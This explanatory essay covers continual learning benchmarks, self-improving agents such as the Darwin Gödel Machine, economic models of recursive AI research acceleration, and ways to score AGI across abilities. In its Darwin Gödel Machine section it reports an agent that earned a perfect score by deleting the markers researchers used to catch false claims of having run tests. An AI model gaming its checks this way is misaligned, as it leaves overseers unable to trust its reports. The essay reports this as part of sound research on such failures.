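The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the expense model, alternating between the two claims would lead to weights of 3 and −1. Replay requires the developer to keep the old data, which may be impossible if a client has demanded its deletion. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, which protects old skills but leaves less freedom to learn new ones. A developer can also freeze the original model and train a small set of extra weights for each task, but the system must then identify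 which set a new job needs.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem of networks forgetting what they have learned is "totally curable", according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast episode. He bases this on the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The published algorithm repeatedly resets a few little-used units so that a network can still learn new things after long training. That is a different problem from forgetting old things, so the algorithm's success is only indirect evidence for Sutton's claim. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, but it has not yet built the trillion-weight learner it is aiming for.

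### Measuring what remains

In 2017 David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed three measures that have become standard. A system learns T tasks in order, and after each one the tester checks it on all of them. If $R_{i,j}$ is its score on task j after learning task i, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

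$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\right)$$

where $b_j$ is the score of an untrained system on task j. Average accuracy describes how good the system is at the end. Backward transfer is the change in its score on each old task since it learned that task, so a negative number means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks help with one the system hasn't practised yet.

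Suppose a system scores 80 per cent on task one. It then learns task two and scores 75 per cent on it, but its score on task one falls to 60 per cent. Its average accuracy is (60 + 75)/2 = 67.5 per cent, and its backward transfer is 60 − 80 = −20 points. If the system scored 55 per cent on task two after learning only task one, and an untrained system would score 50 per cent, its forward transfer is 55 − 50 = +5 points.

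None of these numbers is enough alone. A system that scores 67.5 per cent on both tasks from the start and never learns has the same average, and its backward transfer of zero looks perfect. Forward transfer measures only the score before practice begins, so it misses an important benefit of experience, which is faster learning. A bookkeeper who has used one accounting program may do no better than a beginner in her first minute with another, but still master it in half the time.

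The measures also assume that the tester can go back and repeat old tasks under the same conditions. For agents that work from notes, testers more often compare the experienced system with one that starts fresh on every task. Asawa and colleagues do this with the formula

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average possible. If a fresh agent scores 40 out of 100 and the experienced one 55, experience has given it 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25 per cent. A powerful model that learns nothing gets zero, however high its score.

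### Whether experience helps current agents

*Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, covers six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with badly named tables. The agent isn't told that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars elsewhere. It can send up to 15 test queries per question and scores higher the fewer it needs, so an agent that remembers the database's quirks should improve as it goes. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

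Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the highest normalised gain, 25.4 per cent, with only its full history in the input. Experience helped it most in forecasting sales and tracking radio transmitters, and hardly at all in poker, working on a codebase or epidemiology. Several agents held on to early wrong beliefs even when the feedback contradicted them.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested three models on 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, arranged roughly from easy to hard. Working through the tasks in order with feedback beat starting fresh in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The largest improvement was GPT-5.3-Codex's in healthcare, from 0.38 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the healthcare questions that require an exact match, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.86, but an agent could achieve part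 of that gain by learning what form of answer the grader accepts.

Experience can also save time without improving the final product. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that had kept their earlier work led those starting fresh by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

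Their main measure is the best score so far, averaged over the whole half hour, and it rose for all five agents, by between 3 and 21 points. Much of this could come simply from handing something in sooner. Kimi K3, which had the largest gain, submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier when it had experience. If that solution was worth 70 points, the head start alone would add about 21. An employer would still be glad of the faster work, but a person who has done similar projects for months is usually expected to produce better ones too. (Most of the comparisons come from a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.)

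### Full records against lessons

Results so far give little support to the idea that agents do better with well-organised lessons than with old transcripts. Guan and colleagues found that agents which wrote and maintained a library of skills averaged about 0.58 in three fields, the same as agents that only kept their history and feedback. Written skills helped more with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while full histories helped more with open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, wrote more skills than the others and reused them less.

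Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that plain histories beat dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE but not for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, had a normalised gain of 8.6 per cent for 63 dollars per run, compared with 20.1 per cent for 18 dollars with the full history. Mem0, which stores short memories and fetches the ten most relevant, gained 20.2 per cent for the same 18 dollars. The sequences were also only tens of problems long. A full history is hard to beat while it fits in the input, but it will not fit over the months or years that an employee stays in a job.

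Li and colleagues tested this with 20 text games whose rules are hidden and often absurd. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't, so a model's existing knowledge is little help. With Kimi K3, keeping complete records worked better than the methods that extract lessons. With Claude Opus 5, two methods that rewrite experience into advice reached higher peak performance than keeping the full record. Both models did even better in OpenCode, a harness that lets the model decide when to look back at its files or check a plan.

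People played the same games, so their results can be compared with the agents'. Each person or agent had five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest. The gain in the table is the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few.

| Player | Best attempt | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
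| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent, tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less. But they chose these people for their high peaks, and Opus 5.5 beat the top five as a group on every measure. So in these games, the strongest frozen models with good harnesses improve about as much as very good human players. Each game takes only a handful of attempts, so the result can't show how the two would compare after six months.

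### A career in five steps

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to a real job. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, with each series set in one role. In one, an engineer looks after an old processor design. She first lists the bug fixes that might affect her company's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets the security architect to approve them and finally writes a notice to customers about chips already sold. The later assignments build on the earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each to unlock the next. To pass an assignment, the agent must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items.

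Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness. With feedback and a second try after each failure, it passed 47.7 per cent of all assignments and finished 28 of the 120 series. The harness made a large difference, as the same six models passed an average of 28 per cent in the Hermes-Agent harness and 17 per cent in OpenClaw.

These scores measure sustained work well but learning poorly. Opus 5 passed 86 per cent of first assignments and completed only 23 per cent of the series, but completion would be lower even if its performance had not declined, because it requires five passes in a row. Among the series it was still working on, it passed 66 per cent of second assignments, 69 per cent of third, 85 per cent of fourth and 70 per cent of fifth. The rise from the second to the fourth is not evidence of learning, because the assignments differ in difficulty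 and only the series that had gone well were left. The developers acknowledge that isolating the effect of experience would require running the same agents with their memories reset before each series.

### Are good notes enough?

The argument for counting notes and long inputs as learning is that systems should be judged by what they do. On this view, a system that handles the accounts better in September than in March because of what happened in between has learned on the job, wherever it keeps the information. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook, and argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for others. Companies also rely on written procedures to keep knowledge when staff leave.

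Opponents hold that a fixed set of skills isn't general intelligence, because the world changes and other people adapt. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, in 14 of 15 games. He encircled a large group of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a trick that another program had found. A human champion would surely have noticed the trick after a few defeats. KataGo's weights didn't change between games, so the trick kept working until the developers retrained KataGo.

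Unlike KataGo, a language model can write down how it lost and read the note before its next game, but whether this is enough depends on the skill. A note such as "watch for encirclement" helps a player who can recognise an encirclement forming, and learning to recognise one may take practice that changes the weights. Todd considers another common defence, that models are already intelligent enough for AGI and lack only the right scaffolding, meaning the software around them. He doubts this, and adds that nobody has built AGI until someone has built the scaffolding. This seems right for any definition based on behaviour. By the same reasoning, if someone builds scaffolding that lets a frozen model use notes to improve over months as people do, the model's fixed weights should not count against it.

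### People who can't form new memories

Another objection is that the criterion would exclude some people. In 1953 surgeons treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed much of his hippocampus, and afterwards he could form hardly any lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. Nobody would say that he had stopped being intelligent, so continual learning can't be necessary for intelligence.

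But AGI is usually meant to match the breadth of human ability, and the range of things Molaison could do had narrowed a great deal. He later did simple work at a rehabilitation centre, mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and after six months he couldn't describe the job. He could not have done a bookkeeper's job. So one can accept that a model without lasting memory is intelligent and still deny that it is an AGI.

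Molaison also kept the ability to improve a skill through practice. Over several days he became good at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. A frozen model with a good notebook can keep a record of facts, but its underlying skill doesn't improve with practice.

### Certifying something that keeps changing

The strongest practical argument against requiring continual learning is that it undermines every other test. If a system completes 3,000 tasks without a failure and its weights then change overnight, the result describes the system as it was before the change. The updated system may have learned a customer's bad habit or forgotten a safety rule that it followed perfectly in the test. Updates to its notes cause the same problem, although people can at least read the notes and restore an old copy.

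Human employees also change as they learn, and employers manage the risk with probation periods, spending limits and audits. Software developers can use similar safeguards. They can update a copy of the system with a week's experience, test it on a fixed set of old tasks, and release it only if it hasn't become worse at any important one. The FDA, the American medical regulator, already lets makers of AI medical devices get certain changes approved in advance if they specify what will change and how they will check it.

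This makes learning slower and more expensive, especially if each customer's copy learns different things and needs its own tests. Pooling what the copies learn would cut the cost, but one customer's confidential prices might then appear in another customer's quote. Buyers therefore won't always want continual learning, though it may still be necessary for AGI. A hospital might sensibly prefer to calculate drug doses with a frozen model that it has tested thoroughly, even if a model that learned on the job would come closer to AGI.

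## Self-improvement and building better successors

People use "self-improvement" to mean both an agent rewriting its own program and a model helping to build its successor. Either can happen without the other. A hospital's frozen model will never get better at calculating drug doses, but the company that made it may be using the same model to help build its replacement. An agent can refine its own program for months without helping to build a better model.

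"Recursive self-improvement", in which the improved systems are also better at improving AI, is an even looser term. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, such as a hammer used to make a better hammer. That definition could include almost every technology in history. Other writers reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, as Anthropic does in *When AI builds itself*.

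### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

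Good's argument requires machines that build better successors, but no machine has to alter itself. The first one could stay as it was while its successors overtook it. The argument doesn't really require an ultraintelligent machine either, since a system that only matched the best AI researchers could start the process, especially if its owner could run thousands of copies.

The last step is the weak one, because machines can keep designing better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better again, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Whether the gains shrink like this depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

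### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is the best-known recent example of the other kind of self-improvement. Its name refers to an older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most real software, so Zhang's team tested each change instead.

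The process starts with one simple coding agent, made of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a short program with tools for running commands and editing files. The researchers measure how many programming tasks it solves and put it in an archive. Software then picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads the record of a task that this agent failed and suggests a change to the agent's program. The agent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. If the copy still works, the software tests it on a few tasks, then on more if it does well, and adds it to the archive. Weaker agents stay in the archive because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to something useful a few generations later.

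After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from real software projects, up from 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ones a human programmer might make, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or make several attempts and choose the best. The scores rose less when the original agent made all the modifications, which suggests the improved agents had also become better at improving agents.

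People still set the most important parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine: the language model's weights, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. These never changed, so the system improved only the harness around a frozen model. Improving the harness alone brings diminishing returns. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE2, a 2026 system that similarly improves the tools and instructions for an automated series of experiments and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks.

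Such a loop can also raise the score without improving the agent. Zhang's team tried to use their loop to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these claims.

### When growth speeds up

Economists have a standard equation for the other kind of self-improvement, in which AI does the research behind the next model. Cunningham and colleagues take it from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. With a constant added, it is

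$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

A is the level of AI software. If A doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing. The left side is the growth rate of A, R is research effort and θ is the constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

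If β is positive and a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows as A rises. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research, and that better software also makes them cheaper to run. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort rises in proportion to the software level. Writing R = kA gives

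$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate now rises with A only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, software that is four times as good improves twice as fast. If the values are swapped, it improves half as fast. When the two are equal, the software keeps improving at a constant growth rate with no human effort. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow amounts to assuming that λ is larger than β.

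With the first pair of values, each doubling of A takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the exponents would eventually have to change, but a lot could happen before then.

### Limits on computing

The equation counts only labour as an input to research, but AI researchers also have to train models to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double research effort. Suppose it raises effort only as much as a 25 per cent increase in both researchers and chips would. Effort then grows roughly as the cube root of A, and growth accelerates only if a third of λ exceeds β.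 With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.3, a third of λ is about 0.27, so growth no longer accelerates.

Limited computing could sharply restrict how much AI labour speeds up research. If AI labour and computing substituted for each other as poorly as AI and human effort do in Demirer and colleagues' study of software, and were weighted equally, as they are there, unlimited AI labour alone would raise research effort by no more than 26 per cent. Growth would slow once that gain was used up.

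Better software also reduces the computing needed for experiments, which helps if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but there is some evidence that they aren't. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. They illustrate what this could mean with an extreme model in which ability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising A further does nothing. They also offer a less discouraging explanation, that researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more computing every year. If computing stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

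A change at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that computing power is already scarce. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), new security rules cut the chips assigned to one type of training on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Within the same week, researchers had put enough chips to work on other models to offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

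Better models earn more revenue, which could ease this limit by paying for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software.

The self-improvement loop can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost 50 million dollars each, and AI agents make the first a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from 100 million dollars to 50.5 million, so the whole process is only about twice as efficient. Making the first stage free would then save only another 0.5 million dollars. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary gain a growth spurt.

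### How much of the research AI does

Most figures on AI's share of this work come from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale of automation, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that over 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require a system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without help.

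Anthropic worked out the 26 per cent figure from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI assess AI's work. Even a perfectly accurate figure would be weak evidence about speed. If the tasks Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, the company would get through its research only about 35 per cent faster.

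OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Leaving agents running overnight raises the figure even if the researcher discards everything they produce.

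OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded more often in July than in January. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged these results, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, as distinct from an intern, by March 2028.

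Companies sometimes rely on even weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too good for most of the tests.

### Research without an answer key

Agents do best when a computer can score the result, but even then the easy gains may run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches saves a lot of work at first, but people still have to pick the rest.

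METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1 per cent took people roughly 16 hours. When METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to 10,000 dollars, they made only small contributions. By contrast, the company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat a human baseline in the same kind of contest, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

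However, much research has no score to improve. Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, but a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked members of the original teams to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike what it was given before. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and more money for experiments. It did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and both graders praised its survey of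 earlier work. But they gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may already be better at judging research than at doing it, but concede that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

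The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. No human researcher was given the same six days, so the test doesn't show how far the agents fall short of a person under that deadline. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in much the same ways, but both companies have since released stronger models. It is also unclear how much of a company's progress depends on answering open-ended questions like these rather than on making thousands of small improvements that a computer can score.

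### How fast progress is

A company could hand most of its research to AI and still make progress no faster, so whether its models are improving more quickly is a more direct test than how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times.

In November 2026 METR published a higher estimate after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with METR's range being 1.3 to 3 times. METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use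 of AI, though it is very unsure of this number, and is confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause.

This is the best outside evidence so far, but hardly anyone can check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details would help other companies go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR also warns that tasks that are easy to check may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Individual employees can work much faster while the company still has to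 wait for its experiments to finish.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

A doubling in the pace of progress could be a one-time jump. For example, a new tool that halved the length of every project would make progress twice as fast, but the pace wouldn't keep rising. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the pace keeps rising even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether this is happening. They assume software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. In the equation, that makes λ about equal to β, so growth would be on the borderline if research effort rose in step with the software.

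Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop sustains itself using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Software has to become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI raised programmers' productivity little or not at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

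The answer could easily change. They think the survey's figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already exceed that. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If AI had made researchers only 20 per cent more productive over the first eight points, each of the last eight would have to add about 16 per cent to reach the fourfold gain. A company could measure this much better by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to the others.

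### Whether AGI has to do this

A definition of AGI that required a system to redesign itself would demand more than any person can do. Requiring it to build a better successor is fairer, because AI researchers do that as their job. But most people can't, so a definition based on matching a typical adult wouldn't require it. A definition that covers every job, as Nilsson's does, already includes AI research.

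The requirement may be too easy in another way. A system could be excellent at designing and training models but unable to calm an angry customer or plan a school timetable. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to narrow, easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Such a system might eventually discover, say, a much more efficient way of learning, which would make its successors more general, but it would still not be general itself.

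Self-sustaining acceleration is a particularly poor test of a system because it depends heavily on the system's surroundings. The same system might set off an acceleration at a company with plenty of chips but not at one with few, or when good ideas are easy to find but not ten years later. Cunningham and colleagues propose a more suitable concept, R&D automatability. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, without their help and at the same cost. This describes what the system can do, and testers could check it by repeating experiments like the one by Kirgis and colleagues with many more questions and a human comparison group.

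The best reason to use the criterion anyway is that passing it could matter more than passing any other. If AI systems could do all the research, the supply of skilled people would no longer limit the pace, and several generations of models might arrive in the time that one takes now. Governments and safety researchers would have less time to respond to each, and a small lead over competitors could become a very large one. Anthropic adds that such systems might be harder to keep under control. METR (2026) studies the subject because an acceleration would change its forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

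When OpenAI published its figures, the programmer Willison (2026) said of recursive self-improvement, "I think it's their new AGI". But the two are different, because a narrow research system could start an acceleration in AI research without being an AGI. An AGI that could do any human job might also speed up AI research only modestly, if computing was scarce and the remaining ideas were hard to find.

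## Combining the criteria: the claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than the median person, but it scored only 41.4 per cent on a test of automating office workflows. Whether these results amount to AGI depends on how one combines them. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that Astra trained on, both declared that AGI had arrived, but neither said how he had combined the results.

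### Driving tests and decathlons

A driving test requires the candidate to pass every part, so perfect parking won't get her a licence if she fails the theory paper. A decathlon adds up points, so a great long jump can make up for a slow 1,500 metres. A tester can also require a set number of passes, such as eight tasks out of ten, which allows a few failures but gives no extra credit for an exceptional result.

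Adding up scores makes sense when one ability can make up for another. A slow but careful bookkeeper may be worth as much as a quick one who has to recheck her sums. But it doesn't work when a job needs several abilities together. A translator with excellent French and no Polish can't translate a French contract into Polish, and improving her French won't help.

### Ten domains at ten per cent each

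*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known score that adds up results across abilities. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

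| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | evaluate an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
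| Long-term memory storage | recall what somebody discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | name a colour as quickly as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

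Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system on those tasks by hand or with the best benchmarks available at the time. This makes it hard for developers to train for the test, but two careful testers might reach different totals. The score also leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so it isn't meant to predict which jobs AI will take over.

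A full score is harder to get than the definition suggests. Few well-educated adults would get everything right, since the sample questions include the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture, and many such adults have forgotten calculus or can't keep a beat.

In another way, the list may be too easy. Psychologists found these ten abilities by studying how people differ, so abilities that nearly all adults share, such as remembering over a week what one is trying to do, hardly show up in the statistics. A machine can still lack those abilities. Todd likewise guesses that a score of 100 per cent wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

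The table stops at GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so some of its zeros are probably out of date. One sample task for memory storage is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, which an agent with saved notes can often do. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a part of on-the-spot reasoning that involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models can do this. In early 2026, Todd expected that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would beat GPT-5's total, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100 per cent in every domain.

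### What one zero does to the total

The main published objection is to the averaging. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that excellent mathematics shouldn't make up for having no lasting memory, because people's abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p}+s_2^{\,p}+\dots+s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

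Each s is the score in one domain, from 0 to 100, and p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

The choice of rule greatly affects GPT-5's result. The table below applies each rule to its published scores, to the same scores with memory storage raised from 0 to 30 per cent, and to an imaginary system that scores 57 per cent in every domain.

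| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% | 57% in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 57% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% | 57% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% | 57% |
| Domains with full marks | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Adding a modest memory would raise the ordinary average by three points and the geometric mean by 54. Both increases are misleading measures of progress. The three-point increase understates how much a colleague with some memory differs from one with none. The 54-point increase would treat adding a simple notebook as building half of an AGI.

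Fourati's summary score averages all these means for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent. He starts from a total of 58 per cent for GPT-5 instead of 57. A single zero reduces every mean with p at 0 or below to zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16 per cent. A number a thousand times smaller would have given the same model a geometric mean of 8 per cent.

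Fourati's summary also heavily penalises a single gap. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing in the tenth would get less than 40 per cent, so it would rank below a system that scored 40 per cent at everything, even though most employers would rather have the first. Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer than 57 per cent to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 and 18 per cent in two versions. This is weak support, because the two scales are unrelated.

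A better way to choose p is to estimate it from data. The formula for software output that used Demirer and colleagues' estimate belongs to the same family, with p at −3, and the estimate came from records of how AI and human effort combine in practice. Researchers could estimate p for abilities by measuring how much worse people or agents do at real jobs when they lack one ability. The answer would surely vary with the job, since a radio announcer needs hardly any visual processing and a proofreader can manage without hearing.

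None of this affects which systems score 100 per cent. Each domain contributes at most 10 per cent, so the ordinary average reaches 100 only when a system gets full marks in every domain, as the strictest rule also requires. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore let strength in one domain offset weakness in another when they measure progress, but not when they decide whether a system is AGI. Fourati's criticism matters for partial scores, and for anyone who would declare AGI at 90 per cent, since a system could reach that score with no lasting memory.

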